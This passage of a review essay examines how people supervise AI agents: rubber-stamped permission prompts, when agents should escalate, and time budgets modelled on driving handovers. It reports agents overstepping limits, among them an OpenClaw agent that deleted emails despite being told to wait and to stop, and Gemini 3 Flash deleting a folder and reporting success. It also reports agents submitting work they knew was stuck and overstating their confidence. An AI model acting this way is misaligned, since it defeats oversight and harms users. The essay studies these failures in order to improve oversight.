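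People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to around 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for problems.

That may well be right, but the interruption rate alone can't establish it. A person who approves every step can refuse a bad one, while a person on automatic approval has to interrupt to stop it, so some of the rise may be objections that would previously have been refusals. Anthropic itself suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more help, and notes that the product's default at the time pushed newcomers towards approving every step. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the rest at the outset. The Decoder was more critical, saying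 that experienced users do not intervene much more often even though they grant the agent far more freedom.

The same study also found a trend in the opposite direction. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions could fall because careful supervisors had less to correct as the agent improved, or because supervisors had stopped checking. Telling which requires knowing how many interventions were needed.

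Passi and Singh (2026) observed a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they argue that a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, which echoes Endsley's automation conundrum.

### Mistakes that nobody flags

To find out what supervisors miss, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted mistakes in a coding agent's work. They gave 36 programmers six small Python tasks each, to do with the rigged agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it was wrong and visibly failed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, it was wrong but passed, because the mistake broke a requirement that the checks didn't cover. The researchers had warned all the programmers that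 the checks tested only basic functions.

The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent mistakes with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They usually didn't realize when they had missed one. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The successful attempts took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8, and the programmers spent more of that time not typing. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, but the pauses fit with people stopping to read and think. This is another reason to be wary of using interruptions to measure attention, since a supervisor who is working hard to understand something may do nothing that a computer can log.

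Seeing the agent fail seemed to help participants catch silent mistakes, but only briefly. They caught 12 of the 24 that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after one correct task in between. These numbers are very small, and the overall catch rate was about the same before a visible failure as after one, so this is only weak evidence. It does fit with the Nottingham drivers, whose trust was as high as ever the day after their emergency. In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person recalled that a made-up citation "snapped me out of it", but that alertness may fade after one correct task.

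The evidence from driving and programming therefore supports premise 1, with two qualifications. People do stop checking things that keep turning out fine, but they stop checking some things much sooner than others, and a lot of the inattention is already present on the first day.

### Fewer prompts without closer reading

If constant prompts cause rubber-stamping, an obvious fix is to send fewer. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of emails, airport travel and evening chores. It proposed 18 actions, 11 that the tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

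One group had to approve all 18 actions. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. People in the third group set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and received about 11 prompts on average.

| Who decided which actions needed a prompt | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when prompted |
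|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action needed one | 18 | 40% |
| A model | 10 | 46% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 67% |

The filter made the second group's prompts much more worth reading, since seven in ten concerned an action nobody had asked for, compared with about four in ten in the first group. Even so, people in the second group approved those actions slightly more often than people in the first.

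The third group did worst, partly because its members mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when asked. Selection explains some of the 67%, since anyone who objected strongly to an action could have set it to "never" and would not have seen the prompt. But even counting those automatic refusals, the third group stopped only 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for the first group. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, so the size of that difference is a little uncertain.

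The experiment was a weak test of fatigue. The session took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages, and seven of the 18 actions were bad, so people did not face a long run of harmless ones. Some of the overreach was also fairly helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of people in the first group allowed. But the experiment does undermine the hope that people automatically give the attention they save to the remaining prompts.

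The experiment also didn't test whether people lose track of the work, because everyone followed the same short day. None of these experiments measured both problems in the same supervisors, so it is still an inference that cutting prompts replaces one problem with the other. For example, an agent in auto mode might work for two hours without a prompt. If the automated check then blocks three actions in a row, the prompts return just when the job has become unusual and the user has two hours of work to catch up on.

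Delegating checks to an automated system still looks worthwhile for plainly dangerous commands. A check that stops 89% of them is better than a person who stops 14%, even if that person gradually loses track of the agent's work. Delegation looks less favourable for questions that depend on what the user wants or on facts the agent can't access, such as whether the 200 mismatched billing records were already wrong before the migration. No automated check can settle those questions, and a supervisor who has lost track of the work will struggle with them.

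### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

A good alarm or an interesting plan might reverse the disengagement described so far within minutes. Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that oversight degrades the overseer, through a slow loss of judgement and skill as well as disengagement.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how a supervisor who stops checking could make the agent worse. Developers often judge and train their systems partly by whether users approve of the results. If a tired supervisor approves a fluent, confident summary without checking the work it describes, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour similar summaries that are even easier to approve, whether or not anyone intends this. They present this loop as a possibility, not as something observed in a deployed agent.

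The evidence is stronger for lapses of attention than for lasting decline. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial is nearly a direct example of oversight making the overseer worse, but it happened within one session and might have reversed after a night's sleep. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into chatbots, students and essay writing, and on programmers' accounts of their own experience. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who often delegated long tasks to agents were neither better nor worse at finding silent mistakes than those who rarely did, but with 36 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

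The paper did find that skill matters. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent mistakes, while beginners fixed 17%. If years of delegation did reduce advanced programmers to a beginner's skill, they would fix far fewer of these mistakes.

Of the remedies from Mitchell and colleagues mentioned earlier, planted errors target rubber-stamping. With one planted error a day, the programmer with 100 prompts a day would find something wrong every day instead of once in four weeks, so reading the prompts would start to seem worthwhile. A supervisor who misses a planted error could get a break, a different task or retraining. Rotation brings in someone fresh who has less background knowledge, so it may help a bored reviewer but hurt an engineer who has to understand a long repair. Practice without AI protects skill over the years but won't help a supervisor catch up on the last two hours.

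Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that supervisors write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation can't anchor it. This forces people to think, but nobody could do it 100 times a day, so it suits plans and other large decisions.

Some remedies create new problems. Tracking how fast people review, or how often they disagree with the agent, is a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that the company counts disagreements may start disagreeing just to look attentive.

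One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its supervisor has to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. *Looks Fine to Me* does offer some evidence for adaptation. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks halfway through, and the share of silent mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of this increase, since there was no comparison group without feedback. But even if people can learn from seeing what they missed, nobody shows them this in normal work.

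Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. But they point out that a supervisor needs attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that explanations can inspire unwarranted trust. No interface can make up for a long shift or an unqualified reviewer. The Nottingham drivers' results show both the benefit and the limits of better tools. A display of the car's sensor status made drivers ready to take over 2.1 seconds sooner in the emergency, a real gain out of ten seconds, but it didn't make them check their mirrors more often.

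The most ambitious objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, will make oversight unnecessary and so make premise 2 of the dilemma false. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that a common way of trying to produce them is to train on people's ratings. If worn-out supervisors supply the ratings, their mistakes become part of the training. This is a good reply to developers who rely on human approval alone, but it is weaker against those who train agents on tests with known answers.

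Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of the remedies on people who supervise agents, and call on others to evaluate them. Anthropic's trial planted an error to measure testers' attention, but didn't test whether planting errors improves it. The trial also exposed a practical problem, since a rule that sent everyone who missed a planted error on a break would have applied to 86% of the testers. Yan's experiment comes closer to a real test, because it used rules like those Mitchell and colleagues recommend, which decide in advance what an agent may do alone and so save people's attention for the decisions that need it. With Yan's version of these rules, people approved more overreach.

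A proper trial wouldn't be hard to design. An employer could plant harmless copies of dangerous commands at random among the prompts that programmers see on their own projects, tell half the programmers what they had missed, and compare the two groups a month later.

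## When the agent asks too often, too late or not at all

A Level 3 car can hand over only if it detects that it is reaching its limit. Similarly, even a supervisor who reads every request can help an agent only if something identifies the decisions that need a person.

An agent misses an escalation when it should pass a case to its supervisor but carries on without asking. A car does the same if it fails to detect that the lane markings have disappeared and keeps driving while its driver watches a film. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, describes a run in which the instructions grew from archiving one file to permanently deleting every file in a documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash deleted them all and reported success. In another run, only a lack of funds stopped an implausible $5 million transfer.

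A late escalation reaches the supervisor only when an answer can prevent little or none of the harm. A car makes this error when it detects roadworks three seconds before reaching them. An agent can be late even without a deadline, by acting first and mentioning the problem afterwards. In one set-up in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), two records matched the user's request. One Qwen model mentioned the other match in its final message in 63% of the runs where it went ahead with an irreversible cancellation.

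An escalation is needless when the agent could have handled the matter correctly or the user had already settled it, like a takeover request for a shadow on the road. Each one takes little time, but supervisors who get many of them learn to approve without reading. Needless escalations can also make the agent's work worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, found that irrelevant or unusable answers offset any gains from asking extra questions.

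### A thousand tasks, twenty of them hard

Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, of which 20 are hard enough to need a person. It flags 80% of the hard tasks and 5% of the easy ones. The supervisor therefore gets 16 necessary requests and 49 needless ones, and never sees the other four hard tasks. Only about a quarter of the 65 requests are necessary, despite the 5% false-alarm rate, because there are 49 easy tasks for every hard one.

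Most methods of deciding when to ask measure the agent's doubt, and the agent asks when that doubt passes a threshold. The table shows what might happen if the company moved that threshold. The rates in the top and bottom rows are invented too.

| Setting | Hard tasks flagged | Easy tasks flagged | Requests | Real requests | Hard cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks rarely | 50% | 1% | about 20 | 10 | 10 |
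| Original | 80% | 5% | 65 | 16 | 4 |
| Asks readily | 95% | 20% | 215 | 19 | 1 |

On the most cautious setting, the agent catches three more hard cases than on the original setting but makes 150 more requests, or 50 for each extra catch. At five minutes per request, each extra catch takes more than four hours of the supervisor's time. That might be well worth it for a billing database and absurd for the layout of a slide deck.

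Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the agent has to get better at telling hard tasks from easy ones. If it flagged 90% of the hard tasks and 2% of the easy ones, the supervisor would get about 38 requests and the agent would miss only two hard tasks.

The supervisor sees all 49 needless requests but none of the four misses, so a company that adjusts its agent in response to complaints will tend to make it ask less. Finding the misses requires checking the 935 tasks that the agent did not flag. A random sample of 100 of them would have about a 64% chance of containing no misses.

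Making an agent more capable can also make its requests less worth reading. If an upgrade made 15 of the 20 hard tasks easy and the flagging rates stayed the same, only one hard task would go unflagged, which is an improvement. But the supervisor would still get about 54 requests, and only four would be about hard tasks.

### What a mistake costs compared with a question

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a formula for the best threshold. Let *p* be the agent's chance of being right, *a* the loss from asking and *w* the loss from a wrong action. The average loss is (1 − *p*) × *w* if the agent acts alone and *a* if it asks, so it should ask whenever *p* is below 1 − *a*/*w*. If a mistake is four times as bad as a question, the agent should ask when it is less than 75% sure, and if a mistake is 50 times as bad, when it is less than 98% sure.

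The formula holds only if the supervisor always gives the right answer. If the supervisor is right with probability *q*, the expected loss from asking is *a* + (1 − *q*) × *w*, and the threshold drops to *q* − *a*/*w*. With a supervisor who is right 90% of the time and mistakes that are four times as bad as questions, the agent should ask only when its own chance of being right is below 65%. The agent should therefore ask an inattentive supervisor less often, which is uncomfortable because the agent's own judgement may be no better than before.

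DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured the thresholds that eight models use. They gave each model decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told it how accurate a simple prediction rule was in such cases. They took the threshold to be the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time, which was about 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. By the formula, the Qwen model behaved as if a mistake were just over twice as bad as a question, and the GPT model as if it were 11 times as bad. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, so a company that swaps one model for another may unintentionally change how often its agent asks.

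The models made better decisions about whether to escalate when they were told that a mistake was four times as bad as a question, but the Qwen model improved only when it also used extended reasoning. With both, Qwen's share of correct decisions rose from 62% to 79%, and GPT-5-mini's rose from 65% to 87%.

### How an agent can decide to ask

The simplest method is a fixed rule, like those behind Claude Code's permission prompts. According to the AI Agent Index, these prompts also cover reading files outside the folder where the agent started. A fixed rule works even when the agent is confidently wrong, but it treats good and bad deletions alike and produces many needless requests. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) compared rules on recorded runs. A rule based on whether a tool reads or changes data would have stopped 18 of 29 harmful actions in attacks on agents. A rule based on whether the action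 could be undone would have stopped all 29, with hardly any more requests. Each rule would have triggered about 1,900 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs.

Agents might ask much less often if these rules covered only irreversible actions. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents using its models through its public API and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, agents would make eight requests per 1,000 actions, if somebody had labelled the actions correctly.

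An agent can also state how confident it is and ask when its confidence is low, but the stated confidence tends to be much too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini predicted success 77% of the time after finishing its tasks but had succeeded 22% of the time. With a threshold of 75%, it would not have asked about a task with average confidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agents tend to justify an action they have already committed to, but that their confidence is still useful for ranking. A company could send its supervisor the 65 tasks with the lowest scores, however high those scores are, or correct the scores by comparing past scores with actual results.

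Training can improve the scores themselves. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small agent for accurate confidence while it did household tasks in a text-based simulation. The typical gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. In driving terms, it was better at planned events than unplanned ones, because it could warn its supervisor before starting a task, when there is usually plenty of time, but was less able to do so when a task it could normally do started to go wrong.

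An agent can also try the same task several times and ask for help if the attempts differ. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs by four models and found that all four were more often correct on tasks where they behaved consistently. Part of the reason is that easy tasks produce both consistency and success. Some agents were also consistently wrong. If an agent misunderstands which of two customers the user means, it may pick the wrong one every time. Repeating a task also multiplies the cost of running the agent, and an agent can't empty a real inbox five times to check its consistency, so it has to work on a copy or compare plans.

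Finally, developers can train a rule for when to defer to a person, using examples of when the machine and the person were right. Most such rules treat the person as equally reliable all day. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) gave the rule the person's recent record of right and wrong answers, so that it can send fewer cases to someone who is getting tired. Their method made better decisions than earlier ones in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. Supervisors of AI agents rarely have such a record, because nobody marks most of their approvals as right or wrong.

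Training also works on language models, at least in tests. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked questions about 86% of vague requests and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague or clear. Other methods that asked about equally often differed substantially in accuracy, so the rate of asking alone is a poor measure of how well an agent decides when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got nearly perfect decisions by training a model to work through the costs step by step, but they had told it how likely it was to be right. Without that information, its accuracy fell to about 84%. The model had learned the calculation, but an agent at work must also estimate the most important input, its own probability of being right.

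### Whether agents ask at the right moments

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested for both missed and needless questions in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing, blurring or contradicting information that the agent needed. One database question, for instance, referred to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Human reviewers checked that an agent could not fill the gaps by guessing or looking up the answers. The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only if the question addressed one of the gaps.

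| Model | Database gaps it asked about | Database questions that were relevant | Programming gaps it asked about | Programming questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

None of these models, all from early 2026 or before, came close to the 80% in the 1,000-task example. Their relevance figures are higher than the example's 25%, but every task had several gaps, so there was nearly always something worth asking about. In ordinary work, where most tasks have no serious gap, a larger share of the same models' questions would probably be needless.

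Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had full information, but 39% when it had to find the gaps in the information itself. The drop is steep partly because a task counted as solved only if the agent filled every gap. If a task has four gaps and the agent has a 61% chance of asking about each, it will ask about all four in only about 14% of attempts.

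In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant one and a final reward based on the share of gaps it uncovered. The trained model missed fewer gaps and asked fewer irrelevant questions, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks. Some of the poor results may therefore reflect how developers have trained agents so far rather than a fixed limit.

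Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how an agent's success depends on when it receives information missing from its instructions. They withheld the information and supplied it at a set point in the work. On one group of tasks that used outside tools, agents that learned the missing goal 10% of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, almost as often as agents with complete instructions. Agents that learned it halfway through did so 44% of the time, barely more than the 40% for agents that never learned it. When the missing item was a data source, agents that received it near the end succeeded less often than agents that never received it (25% compared with 33%), although the samples were small.

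In a separate set of office tasks, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. By those points, an answer about a missing goal had lost most of its value.

An agent can detect a goal missing from its instructions before it starts work, just as a car can detect well in advance that its motorway exit is coming. Other gaps are like unexpected roadworks, which the car detects only on the way. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude only the task description, without access to the database, it raised 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. A company therefore can't prevent late questions by making the agent ask them all before it starts.

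Asking a model what it would do is a poor way to find out whether it will ask its supervisor. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with one proposed action. Three computer-science students independently decided whether an agent should act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The models went ahead in 20% to 59% of cases where most students thought an agent should hold back, and held back in 19% to 29% of cases where most thought it should act.

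Pochampally then had the models carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools, and every model asked less often than when it was only judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. But if a company tests its agent with a questionnaire, the agent could miss far more escalations than the company expects.

The three models that Pochampally tested with an explicit policy chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. This is good news where a company can write down when its agent should ask. In many cases it can't, because people disagree. The three students were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

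How often an agent asks also depends on the software around the model. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and the text it works from. In tasks with incomplete or ambiguous instructions, agents asked for clarification in about 27% of runs in the NullClaw harness and 9% to 11% of runs in the other three.

Agents did worst when their instructions left out restrictions, such as which files they must not touch. They completed 77.5% of these tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke a restriction in every task they completed. This scoring is harsh, since the agents had never seen the restrictions. Still, missing restrictions are dangerous because an agent can finish the job with no sign that anything is wrong, whereas a missing goal soon leaves it stuck and gives it a reason to ask.

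In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code, in real work rather than tests, asks questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, the agent's own stops also increased faster than users' interruptions, which is the right direction. But besides its caution about the timing of the stops, Anthropic notes that some of the questions may be unnecessary, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent presents a plan before acting, may affect the figures.

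A record of stops also contains only the questions the agent asked. In the 1,000-task example, it would include the 65 requests but none of the four misses. An agent that asked about 5% of simple tasks and 10% of complex ones would match Anthropic's finding and could still miss most of the complex tasks that needed a person.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In early 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini and had access to her email. Its website opened with the promise that it "clears your inbox" (Fortune, 2026). After it had worked well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, she pointed it at her real one. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

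The agent started clearing the inbox without showing Yue a plan. Her screenshots show her asking from her phone at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything from before 15 February that was not on its keep list. She could stop it only by running to the Mac mini and killing all the processes there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

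Accounts of the damage vary. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reported that the agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails, IBTimes UK wrote of thousands, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. All three rely on what Yue posted.

She attributed this to compaction. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long job approaches that limit, the software replaces the earlier text with a summary. The real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and the summary reportedly left out her instruction to wait. The cause isn't completely settled, though. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that Yue told another user she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she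 could find in the agent's settings, but might have missed something.

This was a missed escalation. The agent was supposed to ask before every deletion and never did, so there was no time budget, and each email was gone before anyone could object. Yue found out only because she noticed the agent's messages on her phone. She seems to have understood the problem within a minute or so, but she had no control that worked from where she was. A driver who notices that a Level 3 car has missed its limit can at least grab the wheel. OpenClaw release 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "please stop" to the phrases that halt the agent, according to the Openclaw Newsletter, which suggests that the software had not recognised her last message as a command to stop.

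Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident, which is premise 1 of the dilemma. But the toy inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction, so even a year of success with it would not have shown whether her instruction would survive compaction.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an openly available model, a simulated inbox and almost the same instruction. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 of the sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Across a wider set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average.

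More capable models lose restrictions too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave leading models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, and the first summary dropped about one of the three on average. In records of real users' sessions, summaries lost instructions about how to work and what not to touch about six times as often as they lost descriptions of what to build. An agent can usually recover a lost description by rereading its own files, but a restriction may exist only in the conversation.

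Some agents also keep notes between sessions, and a note that preserves too much can cause a missed escalation. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user told an agent to "just do it" when it asked about deleting one small file. The agent noted that this user didn't want to be asked for approval, even for irreversible actions. Later the user asked it to remove a step that reapplied the access policy on a storage system. The agent skipped the confirmation when it had the note, but made no unsafe change in ten trials without it.

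To keep instructions from being lost, Wang and colleagues propose storing the user's restrictions separately and adding them back after each summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. This would have made Yue's accident less likely but not impossible. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. A fixed rule in the email software could have refused every deletion until Yue approved it, regardless of what the agent remembered.

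## How much time a supervisor needs and how long an agent can wait

Even the right question doesn't help an agent if its supervisor needs more time than the deadline leaves. Driving researchers have been timing handovers since the early 2010s, but there are almost no comparable figures for supervisors of AI agents. The driving research therefore mainly offers a way to calculate whether a supervisor has enough time.

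### Takeover time plus a buffer

Liang and colleagues write a car's time budget as:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left to finish the manoeuvre after the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. It gives some protection if the driver is slower than the designer predicted. The designer has to choose the buffer before the car issues any request.

The review bases its takeover time on a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases. The mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Four manufacturers separately reported 1,143 takeovers in real cars, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. Simulator results may therefore not transfer well even to real cars, let alone to AI agents.

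Researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues took ten studies that recommended a budget and subtracted the typical takeover time from each budget to find the buffer that remained. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65, so more than two-thirds of the budget came after the driver had begun to act. This is a rough guide because the studies used different criteria for success, such as safe manoeuvres in some and handovers that were both safe and efficient in another.

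An average takeover time is a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers need. Suppose nine drivers each take 2 seconds and a tenth takes 9.2. Their average is 2.72 seconds, as in the meta-analysis. Adding the average buffer gives a time budget of 8.72 seconds, which is generous for nine of them, but the tenth hasn't touched the controls when it runs out. Real takeover times are similarly skewed, with most drivers fairly quick and a long tail of slow ones. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites an earlier review which argued that designing for the average driver excludes a large part of the driving population. Even the meta-analysis's 19.79 seconds is a mean, so some of the drivers included in it must have taken at least that long.

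Drivers also take longer to resume control when they are not under time pressure. According to the review that Eriksson and colleagues cite, they took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer, depending on what else they were doing. A short measured takeover time may therefore show only that the driver was under time pressure.

Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes first improve and then decline as warning time increases. They expect safety to level off at a high level, while comfort and efficiency get worse. A very early request could also be dangerous, since a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The proposal describes only the general shape of the curve, and nobody has yet fitted it to data. The best warning time also seems to depend on the driver and the road. In one study, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15, and in another, 7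 seconds suited speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h.

### Starting to act and understanding the road

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 BMW employees in a motorway simulator at 120 km/h and gave them a visually demanding task on a screen. They told the drivers that the automation was flawless and would alert them if they had to take over. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved away to reveal a crash in their lane, and the takeover request sounded 5 or 7 seconds before they would have hit it. The researchers compared 28 of these drivers with 13 people who had driven the same road manually, with no warning sound.

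| Average result | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking after automation | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering after automation | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given the 5-second warning reacted faster than the other group, but three of them couldn't cope, and the group's responses included needless full stops and swerves onto the hard shoulder. The middle lane was empty, but in both groups only a minority of drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes.

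The acceleration figures measure how hard the drivers braked and swerved. Drivers coming out of automation manoeuvred two to three times as hard as the manual drivers, which is unlikely to be chance, though the difference between the 5-second and 7-second groups could easily be. Shortage of time can't be the whole explanation, because drivers with the 7-second warning had more time left after reacting than manual drivers who saw the crash 5 seconds ahead, and they still manoeuvred harder. The drivers coming out of automation lacked the knowledge of the surrounding traffic that the manual drivers had built up on the way. The groups were small, though, and one of the manual groups had only five people.

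Pampel, Large and colleagues, in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, compared 5 seconds' notice with 50 in non-emergency handovers. Sixteen drivers each made four trips through a slow-moving motorway jam in a Nottingham simulator, playing Tetris on a tablet during two of them. The traffic cleared just before the automation ended. Because drivers couldn't take over early, the experiment did not measure takeover time, but it did measure speed, lane-keeping and gaze over the first 60 seconds of manual driving.

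After the long notice, drivers sped up sooner on the clear road, so they averaged 63.9 mph, compared with 60.7 mph after the short notice. The gap had almost closed by the end of the minute. Pampel and colleagues interpret the earlier acceleration as a sign of better awareness of the changed traffic. That is plausible, but speed is an indirect sign of understanding, and the drivers' gaze patterns, which might have supported the interpretation, did not differ significantly.

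Oddly, drivers who had not been playing Tetris kept their lane less steadily at first, and after the short notice they needed up to 25 seconds to settle. Perhaps the game had kept the other drivers alert, or perhaps the drivers without it were turning the wheel to try to switch the automation off, but sixteen people are too few to tell.

Neither experiment gives a number that could be applied to an AI agent, but both show why the time to a first response is a poor measure of how long a person needs. A supervisor can click "approve" about as fast as a driver can grab the wheel, and the click is even weaker evidence of what they have understood.

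### Twenty-two minutes of work in a 15-minute budget

For a supervisor of an AI agent, the time needed has four parts:

time needed = noticing + reading in + deciding + carrying out

Noticing lasts from when the agent sends its request until the supervisor sees it. Reading in means finding out what the agent was doing, what has gone wrong and what depends on it. The supervisor then chooses what to do, and carrying out that choice lasts until it takes effect.

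In the invented billing example, the supervisor notices the message after 12 minutes, spends 8 minutes working out what the 200 mismatched records mean, and takes 2 minutes to decide to postpone the run. Postponing it takes one click, which adds almost no time. The total is 22 minutes, but the billing run starts after 15. The supervisor is 7 minutes too late, even though they were not especially slow once they had seen the message.

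| Version of the example | Noticing | Reading in | Deciding | Carrying out | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 12 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 7 minutes late |
| Louder alert | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 1 minute to spare |
| Better briefing | 12 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 17 | 2 minutes late |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 6 minutes to spare |

A louder alert, such as a phone call instead of an email, shortens only the time a supervisor takes to notice the message. Once they open it, a better briefing shortens the time they take to understand the situation, and perhaps to decide. Here the louder alert helps more because noticing took the longest. A better briefing would help more for an engineer who answers every page within a minute and then spends half an hour reconstructing what an agent did to a network.

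The agent could also ask a smaller question. If it had asked only whether to postpone the run, and left diagnosing the 200 records for later, the supervisor might have needed only a minute to read the message and a minute to decide. The total would then be 14 minutes, even with the quiet alert.

The agent can also lengthen the time budget by asking earlier. If it had compared the databases while copying them and found the mismatch 10 minutes sooner, the supervisor would have had 25 minutes and could have finished with 3 to spare. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which studies questions to people with limited attention, points out that an agent that asks early can continue other parts of the task while it waits. It can also keep looking for the answer itself, and withdraw the question if it finds one before the person gets to it. A car that meets unexpected roadworks can rarely do any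 of this.

As with cars, a longer time budget isn't always better. A supervisor who gets a question on Monday about something due on Friday may put it off and forget it. If they answer at once, the facts may have changed by Friday.

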